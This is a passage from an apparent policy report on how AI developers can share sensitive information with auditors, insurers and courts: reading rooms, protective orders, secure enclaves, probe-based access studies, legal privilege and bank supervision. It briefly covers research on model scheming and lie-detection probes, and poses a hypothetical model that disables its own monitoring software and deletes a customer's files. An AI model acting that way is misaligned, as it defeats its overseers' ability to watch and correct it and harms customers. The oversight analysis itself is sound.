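Graded access relies on some files being much more sensitive than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a company's internal auditors need into four types. Governance documents, such as organisation charts, are the safest to share. Written procedures come next, then operational evidence such as interviews and incident records, and then technical material such as weights and system logs. An outside evaluator could begin with the first two types and ask for the others when a particular question requires them.

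The developer can also limit how long access lasts and how much the evaluator can retrieve. Gomez and colleagues report that when Apollo Research studied scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI let it read the models' raw chains of thought for a fixed period, with a cap on the rate of requests. A cap makes it hard to copy enough reasoning to train a rival model, but it also makes rare misbehaviour harder to find. Apollo has since argued for access to reasoning in bulk.

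An overseer can sometimes study data without seeing it, by sending a program to the developer's server and getting back only the result. EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked with the non-profit OpenMined to investigate a non-public training dataset this way.

A developer can use separate teams to limit how many people learn a secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the auditing team, on the developer's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. At least two people should see it, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. They suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive even for this smaller group. Auditors would then depend on the accuracy of the summaries, so they should be able to compare a random sample with the originals.

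### How courts protect secrets from an opponent

Courts have used reading rooms and separate teams for years, in harder conditions than those of an audit, because the two sides in a lawsuit are often competitors. Each side must give the other relevant evidence, including secrets, so judges issue protective orders that control who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from a group of authors' copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in the Southern District of New York, has three tiers.

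| Tier | Who may see the material | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The other side's lawyers, experts and any staff who need it for the case | Staff and experts sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Outside lawyers, named in-house lawyers and vetted experts | Executives and engineers may not see it |
| Source code | Outside lawyers and up to three vetted experts | They read it on a computer with no network connection, and may print no more than 50 consecutive pages |

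Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit. They must return or destroy it within 60 days of the end of the case and certify that they have done so, though they may keep archive copies of court papers and their own work. Either side can challenge a confidentiality label at any time, and the judge decides if the two can't agree. The METR contracts described earlier had no such process.

The New York Times case shows how the middle tier keeps secrets from people who could exploit them. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025), each side may name up to five in-house lawyers to read "attorneys' eyes only" material, but none may have a role in which they could use it for business or editorial decisions. OpenAI's and Microsoft's agreements with other companies are more sensitive, and in-house lawyers can't read them without permission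 from both parties to the agreement.

One rule from the lawsuits brought by authors would work badly in AI oversight. Before showing an expert the most sensitive material, a lawyer must confirm that the expert has never worked for or advised a direct competitor. The court order counts any company that develops AI for sale as a competitor, so the rule would exclude most experienced evaluators, including anyone who worked on METR's review of four developers. The order also has a sensible fallback. The lawyer can name the expert and explain the problem, and the developer then has ten days to ask the judge to block the disclosure. An audit contract could use this fallback as its normal rule, with a neutral expert in place of the judge.

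### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

The most useful precedent is the procedure by which the New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data for their articles. Futurism reports that a similar agreement, with authors including Sarah Silverman, was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view this data. The newspapers' version, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024), works like this:

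1. The newspapers give five days' notice of an inspection, and name each reviewer at least five business days before that person's first visit.
2. OpenAI provides a secured laptop at its San Francisco offices or another secure location. The laptop connects only to the computer that holds the data, and a guide explains how OpenAI has organised the files.
3. Reviewers show photo identification, sign a log and leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside.
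4. They search the data with the tools provided, and can ask OpenAI to install their own software. With notice, their searches can run around the clock.
5. They take notes on a separate computer. They may record statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy the data itself.
6. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody is copying data. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby where reviewers can talk.
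7. To take away an extract, reviewers save it in a special folder. OpenAI has seven business days to hand it over or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

An evaluator could use almost all of this unchanged. The right to install software matters most, because no one can read a training dataset by eye. Reviewers can also return as often as they need, whereas the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in August depended on invitations. The procedure can also be reused. In March 2025, Microsoft agreed to nearly the same terms in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), for data used in the later stages of training. A standard version for audits would spare each evaluator a separate negotiation.

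Judges sometimes require more than a reading room. In another case brought by authors, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete English-language dataset under a sealed security plan, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI also had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges thought users had enough privacy because the number of conversations was limited, identifying details were removed and a protective order was already in place. The same steps would let a developer share usage logs with an auditor.

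### What went wrong in the reading room

The newspapers' inspection also showed the main weakness of working on someone else's computer, which is that the owner can erase the work. OpenAI had supplied two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its own systems). By mid-November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports that the newspapers lost a week of results and called the deletion accidental.

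An auditor could lose its work in the same way. Its contract should require the developer to keep a sealed backup of the auditor's files and forbid engineers from changing the machine without warning.

A worse problem is that reviewers can search only what the developer has put in the room. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its own training datasets. According to *OpenAI blocked copyright discovery in sanctionable offense, US news outlets say* (Whitford, 2026), the plaintiffs say OpenAI obstructed them for two years, and the penalties they want could settle key facts in the case. These are one side's accusations, but even with a judge supervising, the two sides were still arguing about access almost two years after agreeing on the procedure. An auditor with a few months for the whole job would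 need such disputes settled in days.

### Why courts can enforce these terms

The newspapers could at least complain to a judge, who can order a developer to open its files, decide whether a secrecy label is justified and punish either side for breaking the rules. Everyone covered by the protective order in the authors' case acknowledges that a wilful violation could put them in contempt of court, which can mean fines or jail.

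Courts do use these powers. *Protective order violations lead to sanctions in Uber MDL litigation* (Data Protection Report, 2026) describes a case that included a dispute over an unauthorised search of the evidence. The court also told the parties to consider relaxing the protective order so that lawyers could make limited use of confidential material in other lawsuits. A judge can therefore loosen confidentiality as well as enforce it, which is one reason developers may prefer a private contract.

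A private contract is harder for both sides to enforce. If an evaluator leaks a secret, the developer has to discover the leak, sue, and prove what it lost. If the developer withholds a promised file, the evaluator could also sue, but it would have trouble quantifying the harm from an incomplete review and would probably lose the developer's cooperation. In practice, the evaluator can only withdraw or, if the contract allows it, publish a complaint.

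The two sides could come closer to the protection a court provides by appointing an arbitrator in advance, setting deadlines of a few days and agreeing on payments for each kind of breach. But an arbitrator can't jail anyone and may need a court's help to enforce a decision. A law that requires audits can provide stronger backing. Starting in 2028, for example, an Illinois law will penalize developers that skip required audits.

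### Evaluation inside secure hardware

Secure hardware relies less on promises and also protects the evaluator's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that current methods protect these secrets poorly. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in its training data, and a later model could score well because it was trained on the answers.

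The technology is called a secure enclave: a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, and outsiders can compare it with the fingerprint of the software they expect. This check is called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use an enclave to test a model:

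1. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
2. Each checks the fingerprint of the software.
3. If necessary, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
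5. Each reviews and approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

The approval step protects both sides, but it also lets the developer veto any test. A developer could reject an awkward question about its model's behaviour by objecting to the code.

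### The trials so far

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a secure enclave in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The trial ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds of computing.

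The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out together, but it could not show that either would trust the method with a real secret, because both the model and the data were public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed this "central milestone". The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide. A large model also needs many chips working together, and their timing might reveal something about the model.

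Google's 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the first to use real secrets on both sides. The auditing body AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested the model with private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The technical report is more cautious than the announcement. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the team found it too hard to rewrite in a form AVERI could check. AVERI knew this and went ahead with the test. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them, but here Google was both the cloud company and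 the model's owner. AVERI's questions were probably safe, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the announcement implies. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would have made the test more convincing.

Attestation also verifies the software but not which model the developer uploaded, so an evaluator needs other proof that its weights are the ones customers use. The 2026 test used a small model on a single chip, while Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected machines. They now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Voluntary standards could help, and NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform them.

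### Whether more data or computing power can replace access

An overseer that can't see inside a model might compensate by asking it more questions or analysing the answers with more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how many answers the probe received, how large it was and how deep its access to the model went. The deepest access included the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps between a question and an answer.

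| Task | Models tested | What helped most | Could data or computing power replace access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More answers and a larger probe | Largely, because access added little |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals | No |
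| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | Only partly |

The fairness result makes sense because unfair treatment shows up in the answers themselves. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of answers, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

On the manipulation task, a probe given only the model's final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many answers it received. The fake answers were real outputs of the same model, so nothing about them looked wrong. But the model's internals could show that an answer didn't belong to its question.

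Lie detection fell in between. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average. But for one model, Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

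Auditors and developers can use these results to bargain over access. An auditor checking for discrimination could give up access to internals in return for many more queries. An auditor that suspects the developer of faking answers should refuse that trade. A developer worried about exposing its whole model could offer access to a single hidden layer. The two sides should agree on the audit's purpose before they negotiate access.

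The exact numbers shouldn't go into a contract for a frontier model. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the language models were openly available ones, probably far smaller than the leading developers' best. The probes were also trained on lies the models had been instructed to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, deeper access made the results worse. A frontier model that deceives people without being instructed to might be even harder to catch.

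Better probes might achieve more with the same access, so the study can't establish the minimum an auditor needs. Researchers would need full access to repeat it on a frontier model, which developers are reluctant to give, or the developer would have to run the comparison itself. The study also didn't test access to weights, training data or company documents, so a developer can't cite it as a reason to withhold incident records.

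### What these arrangements leave unsolved

All four arrangements limit copying better than they limit what reviewers learn, because reviewers remember what they read. An enclave reveals much less, but its result can also be secret, such as a score showing that an unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals.

The public still learns only what the overseer is allowed to tell it. Disclosure is more likely in a lawsuit. Under the paper's protective order, confidential material does not automatically stay sealed once someone files it in court, and anyone who files under seal must also publish a redacted copy. A voluntary audit has no such rule unless the contract includes one.

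## Insurers, lawsuits and the loss of legal privilege

The newspapers could search OpenAI's training data because each side in a US lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence. The same rule worries developers' lawyers when an insurer or auditor asks for a candid safety report. Someone later harmed by a model might obtain the report and use it to prove that the developer knew about the danger. This is a good reason to protect a lawyer's analysis of a likely lawsuit, but a poor reason to withhold most safety reports, because a plaintiff could probably get them from the developer anyway.

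### What an insurer needs to know

To set a price, an insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how much it would cost. If a developer wants a $500 million policy and the chance of having to pay the full amount is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $5 million. The premium must exceed that to cover the insurer's costs and the capital it holds in reserve. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the expected loss could be from $1 million to $25 million. The insurer will probably base the premium on a loss near the top of that range or refuse to sell the policy.

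Incident records, near misses and tests of safeguards would narrow the range. The insurer also needs to know how many customers rely on the same model, because one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. It should read the developer's contracts too. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's stock-market filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. The insurer doesn't need model weights or a training recipe for any of this.

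### The duty to disclose

A developer that hides a serious problem from its insurer may lose its cover. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, each party to an insurance contract must disclose the material facts that it knows and the other party can't find out. A fact is material if it would reasonably influence the insurer's view of the risk or the questions it asks. If the developer conceals such a fact, even unintentionally, the insurer can rescind the policy, cancelling it from the start. In many other states, buyers must answer questions truthfully but usually don't have to volunteer information unless their silence would amount to fraud.

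English law also matters, because insurers at Lloyd's of London cover many unusual risks. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a careful insurer that it needs to ask more. If the business deliberately or recklessly fails to do so, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premiums.

For an honest mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the full facts. If it would have refused the business, it can cancel the policy and return the premiums. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

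payment = claim × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged

A developer that paid $2 million for a policy that should have cost $5 million would receive only $40 million for a $100 million claim.

### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether they cover it, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The exclusions will also cause disputes. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that businesses already use AI to write marketing material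 and screen job applicants, so an insurer could try to apply a broad exclusion to ordinary claims.

Some insurers sell specialist policies instead, mostly to businesses that use AI or build products with it. Munich Re covers losses when a system performs worse than its maker promised, and Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, assesses a system before covering it. The AI Underwriting Company ties its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires an outside audit and repeated attempts to make the agents misbehave. These insurers mainly need test results for a particular product, so they can do much of their work without a frontier developer's secrets.

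Frontier developers have more trouble getting insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't pay all of it. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

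Better information would improve insurers' expertise but wouldn't do much to increase their capacity, so they might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. OpenAI has considered insuring itself, possibly through a "captive", an insurance company that it would own. With a captive, OpenAI wouldn't have to show its files to a sceptical outsider, but it would also lose a useful check on its safety.

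Developers and insurers have said little publicly about what non-public information insurers receive, so it is hard to tell whether fear of lawsuits has kept developers from sharing safety reports with insurers or whether insurers have mostly not asked for them.

### Two kinds of legal protection

US law protects a developer's communications with its lawyers in two ways, and a developer can lose one without losing the other.

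| | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | Confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice | Material prepared because of expected litigation |
| Can an opponent overcome it? | Rarely, for example if the client wanted help with a crime or fraud | Sometimes for factual material, if the opponent badly needs it and can't get an equivalent; hardly ever for a lawyer's opinions |
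| How does a developer lose it? | By voluntarily showing the material to an outsider, usually even under a confidentiality agreement | By showing the material to an opponent, or to someone likely to pass it to one |

Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covers the underlying facts. An engineer who saw a model delete a customer's files can't refuse to testify about it on the grounds that she told the company's lawyer.

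### Showing a legal opinion to an auditor

The most helpful case for developers is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (2010). Dow Chemical was disputing the taxes on two partnerships with the government. It had shown its financial auditor, Deloitte, an internal memo and a tax opinion from its outside lawyers, because Deloitte wouldn't otherwise give Dow's accounts a clean audit opinion. The government conceded that both documents were work product but argued Dow had waived the protection by sharing them.

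The court disagreed. It found that Deloitte couldn't be Dow's opponent in the kind of lawsuit the documents concerned, because Dow expected that dispute to be with the tax authorities. It also found that Dow could reasonably expect Deloitte not to pass the documents to Dow's opponents, because Deloitte's professional code forbade it to disclose a client's confidential information without consent. The court was also reluctant to discourage companies from being candid with their auditors.

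Courts have not recognised an equivalent professional code for AI evaluators, so their contracts must create a firm duty of secrecy. The D.C. Circuit noted that it had previously found a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible" too weak. A contract that lets an evaluator publish whatever it likes could also be too weak. The developer can avoid this by letting the evaluator publish its conclusions about the model while forbidding it to disclose the lawyers' documents.

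The ruling preserved only work-product protection, and voluntary disclosure would still waive attorney-client privilege. It also doesn't make an auditor's own analysis secret. Deloitte had written a third document, a memo about a meeting with Dow's lawyers, and the appeals court told the lower court to check how much of it recorded the lawyers' thinking and how much could be released.

Sharing information with insurers is harder than sharing it with auditors because an insurer may refuse to pay a claim. If a developer and its insurer later disagree about whether the developer disclosed a danger, a report on that danger will be central to the dispute. A developer is probably safer showing its lawyers' analysis to an insurer that is helping it fight a claim than to one that is still deciding what to charge, because the first insurer also wants to defeat the claim.

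### When there is no protection to lose

The Capital One case shows why most safety reports wouldn't be work product in the first place. In 2019, an intruder obtained the bank's data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank hired a law firm, which hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers sued and demanded the report.

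In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an incident response report written by the cybersecurity firm Mandiant. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains that, to withhold the report, the bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation. The bank met the first requirement but failed the second, because it already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services and had first paid for the work from a budget for "business critical" expenses.

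Capital One had also given the report to its financial auditor, its regulators and about 50 employees outside its legal department. The judge who first ordered the report's release said this sharing did "not necessarily constitute a waiver", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, but treated it as evidence that the bank wanted the report for business and regulatory reasons.

Frontier developers assess their models' risks whether or not they expect a lawsuit. California requires large developers to publish summaries of those assessments, and an insurer may want one before renewing a policy. A report written for such purposes would probably not count as prepared in anticipation of litigation, even if a lawyer commissioned it. The developer therefore gives up little legal protection by showing it to an auditor.

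Sharing a report can still hurt the developer in practice, because a plaintiff may learn that the report exists and can subpoena the auditor as well. But a court can also order a developer to produce a report it has kept to itself.

### Showing privileged files to one outsider only

Developers would worry less if they could show a privileged document to one outsider and keep it from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1977). A company had given the Securities and Exchange Commission material from its lawyers' internal investigation, and the court held that the company could still keep the material from a private plaintiff. The court feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate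 them, according to vLex's *Ninth Circuit Rejects 'Selective Waiver' Of Attorney-Client Privilege In Government Investigations*.

Other appeals courts have not followed it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Pictures Corporation, et al v. USDC-CALA* (2012), a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had given privileged files to federal prosecutors investigating the theft of those files. The prosecutors had promised not to show the files to private parties, but the court held that the heirs had lost the privilege and that DC Comics could have them. The court joined nine other federal appeals courts in rejecting selective waiver, according to JD Supra (2012).

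The Ninth Circuit's decision matters most for AI because it applies in California. Even the Eighth Circuit's rule might not preserve privilege for files shown to an insurer or a private auditor, since *Diversified* concerned disclosure to a government agency. Congress has made an exception for banks that show privileged files to their supervisors, but not for AI developers.

A legal duty to disclose might help a developer keep privilege over what it shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) notes that a future court might treat disclosure under stronger pressure as involuntary. A developer facing penalties under Illinois's audit law from 2028 could make that argument more easily than one that hired an auditor under the White House accord.

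### A report the insurer would want to see

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. During one such episode the model deleted a customer's files, and the customer is threatening to sue. The developer commissions a report from outside testers on how often the model disables its monitoring, why, and how to stop it. The developer's lawyers add a chapter on the customer's chances in court. The developer's insurance is due for renewal next month.

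| What the insurer sees | Likely effect on the lawsuit | Likely effect on the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | The developer loses attorney-client privilege for the legal chapter and may lose work-product protection too | The insurer can't complain that the developer hid the problem |
| The testers' findings only | Little change, because the customer could probably obtain them anyway | The insurer has the facts it needs |
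| A one-page summary | Little change if it contains only facts | Safe if it is accurate and the developer answers further questions |
| Nothing | The customer may still obtain the findings | The insurer may later rescind the policy or reduce the payment |

The developer should share the testers' findings with the insurer and withhold the legal chapter. The duty to disclose mainly concerns facts, which privilege doesn't protect, so the developer can usually satisfy the insurer without disclosing its lawyers' advice. It should have the findings and the legal advice written as separate documents from the start.

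If the developer discloses its findings, the insurer could raise the premium or exclude this behaviour from the policy. But withholding them could cost the developer far more, because the customer's lawyers may obtain the findings and quote them in court, which would show the insurer what the developer had left out.

### Using privilege to bury safety findings

Critics can reply that privilege lets companies hide bad news. A developer could have its lawyers commission every worrying test and then refuse to show anyone the results. American tobacco companies did something similar with research on smoking, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege to conceal it.

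Even honest efforts to preserve privilege can make a company less safe. After the Capital One ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell suggested that companies consider whether they need a written report and, if they do, limit who sees it outside the legal department. That advice is sensible for litigation, but the engineers who train and monitor a model need to read the report to fix the problem, and an auditor needs a written record to check whether they did.

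The court suggested that it would be better to use different investigators or scopes of work for legal and business purposes. A developer could have one team write an ordinary safety report for engineers and overseers, and another help its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. This would cost more, but the developer would have no reason to put the safety report under its lawyers' control.

### Protecting candour by law

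Legislators could also make candid reviews less risky, as they have in medicine and aviation. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations. People who sue the hospitals generally can't obtain those analyses, though patients can still get their medical records. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its final reports on air accidents. Lawyers can't use those reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the investigators' factual findings.

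| Reform for AI | What it would protect | What an injured person could still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital-style privilege | Analyses sent to an approved safety organisation | Original logs, transcripts and incident records | Developers might label ordinary records as analysis |
| Selective waiver | Privileged files shown to an overseer | Anything that was never privileged | It wouldn't help with most safety reports |
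| An air-accident rule | An overseer's final report, but only from use as evidence | The underlying facts | Victims would have to pay their own experts to prove the cause |

The hospital rule would need changes for AI. Patients have a right to their own records, but someone harmed by an AI agent may have no record of what the agent did. An AI version should therefore guarantee injured people access to the relevant logs. It should also exclude reports that other laws already require. Florida's Supreme Court had to decide this issue for hospitals in 2017, ruling that they couldn't use the federal Act to withhold incident reports required by state law.

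The air-accident rule suits AI better where the public needs to know about a danger, because everyone can read the report. A narrow hospital-style privilege makes more sense for internal analyses that a developer would otherwise never write down. It should apply only if the developer gives the full analysis to an independent overseer who is free to publish a warning.

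## Confidential supervisory information: how bank regulators keep and share secrets

American banks already give government supervisors the kind of candid internal records that AI developers hesitate to share. Three federal agencies do most of this supervision. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many of the remaining state banks. Their examiners can read almost anything in a bank. The law keeps most of what they learn and conclude, known as confidential supervisory information (CSI), secret from the bank's customers, investors and rivals.

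### What counts as CSI

The Fed's regulation, 12 CFR Part 261, appears in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*. It defines CSI as non-public information that falls under FOIA's exemption for bank examinations, including anything "created or obtained in furtherance of" the Fed's supervision, investigations or enforcement. Typical examples are:

- examination reports
- ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5 and cover matters such as capital, management and liquidity
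- private demands for correction, which the Fed calls "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent
- letters between the bank and its examiners

Information derived from confidential supervisory information (CSI) is also CSI, but a bank's ordinary business records are not, as long as they stay in the bank's possession and don't reveal what the supervisor thinks. In an example from OCC (2026), a business plan on the bank's own computer is an ordinary record, but the copy an examiner takes away is CSI.

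| Document | The bank's copy | The regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| A business plan | Ordinary record | CSI |
| A report to the board with one paragraph quoting an examiner | Only that paragraph is CSI | CSI |
| An examiner's letter demanding better controls | CSI | CSI |
| A final enforcement order that the law requires the regulator to publish | Public | Public |

Because of this split, a bank can't make an embarrassing record secret by sending it to its regulator. The boundary is less clear for documents that a bank writes in response to an examiner's criticism but that don't mention the criticism. Commenters asked about these documents when the Federal Reserve last revised its rule, and it declined to give a general answer (*Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, 2020). A cautious bank will probably treat them as secret.

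The OCC and the FDIC protect similar material under different names, "non-public OCC information" and "exempt records".

### From the examination to the secret file

The system works in this order:

1. Examiners ask for records. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs, so the bank can't refuse because a file is embarrassing or contains a trade secret.
2. They write down their conclusions and send them to the bank.
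3. The regulator owns the result. Under the Fed's rule, CSI remains the Fed's property even when the bank holds a copy.
4. The bank may not disclose the information, or use it for an unauthorised purpose, without written permission from the Fed's general counsel. The rule makes exceptions for certain recipients.
5. The regulator may share the information with other agencies.

The exceptions cover the people a bank needs in order to run its business and fix its problems.

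| Recipient | Terms under the Fed's rule |
|---|---|
| Directors, officers and employees of the bank and its affiliates | When necessary or appropriate for business purposes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | When necessary or appropriate for their legal or auditing work |
| Consultants, technology suppliers and other service providers | A written contract, a need for the information in their work, and a written promise of secrecy; the bank must keep a record of these disclosures |
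| Everyone else, including shareholders and journalists | Only if they convince the general counsel that they have a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality |

Before 2020, a bank's outside lawyers and auditors had to read CSI on the bank's premises and could not keep copies, and consultants could see it only with the Fed's approval. The Fed's 2020 rule removed these restrictions. The Fed had planned to make lawyers and auditors sign special agreements, but dropped the idea to match the OCC's rules.

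Insurers are not on the list. In 2005 the agencies warned banks not to reveal their supervisory ratings to insurers, some of which had been asking for the ratings when selling liability cover for directors.

The Fed also rejected several requests for wider sharing in 2020. Some commenters wanted it to let banks that had been through the same review compare results. The Fed replied that competitors might misuse market-sensitive information, and that advice meant for one bank might not suit another. It also declined to let banks disclose CSI to merger partners, or to investors where the bank believed securities law required it. It wanted a common approach with the other agencies on those two questions.

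Regulators share CSI with each other much more freely. The Fed may give it to the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state bank supervisors for any legitimate supervisory purpose, with or without a request. Most other agencies, including the police, must apply in writing, state what they need the information for and why they can't get it elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on.

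### Penalties

Regulators can fine banks and individuals who misuse confidential supervisory information (CSI), and can ban individuals from banking. In 2016 the Fed fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million for using CSI in presentations to clients. A Goldman employee who had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had obtained some of the material from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

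Prosecutors can treat unauthorised disclosure as theft of government property under 18 U.S.C. § 641, which carries a fine or prison. That threat became less certain in 2022, when a federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not a "thing of value" under that law. The OCC also now says it does not expect to refer a disclosure for prosecution except in extraordinary circumstances.

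### Three legal supports

Regulators can credibly promise secrecy because three pieces of law limit access to their files through public-records requests and lawsuits.

FOIA's Exemption 8 lets agencies refuse public-records requests for material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports on financial institutions. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't require the agency to show that the information is commercial or came from the bank, so it protects an examiner's own conclusions as well as the bank's files. As with FOIA's other exemptions, the agency must still foresee harm from disclosure to withhold the material.

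Exemption 8 doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. To resist such orders, regulators rely on the bank examination privilege, which federal judges developed to keep discussions between banks and examiners frank. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't waive it. It protects opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it. Judges typically consider how relevant the document is, whether the same evidence exists elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government played, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future.

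The third support is 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress enacted in 2006 to protect banks' legal privilege. Showing a lawyer's advice to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege, but a bank that gives privileged material to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor in the course of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else. For example, the supervisor can read a lawyer's memo about a loan scandal, and the bank can still withhold the memo from people suing over the scandal.

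This provision covers only disclosure to the listed authorities, so it doesn't protect a bank that shows the same memo to its outside auditor. It also doesn't settle whether a supervisor can force a bank to hand over privileged material, which banks and regulators have long disputed.

### One finding, from the examiner to a shareholder's lawyer

Suppose Fed examiners discover that a bank has never tested the model it uses to predict how many depositors would leave in a crisis. They write to the bank's directors to describe the failure, call the bank's risk management weak and demand fixes within six months.

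The directors discuss the letter, and the part of their minutes that describes it becomes CSI. The chief risk officer hires a consultant to fix the model. The consultant signs a confidentiality agreement, and the bank records the disclosure. The outside auditor also reads the letter, because weak controls could affect the accounts. The bank's lawyers write a memo on whether the directors could be liable. The bank can show that memo to the examiners without losing privilege against others, but it risks losing privilege if it shows the memo to the auditor.

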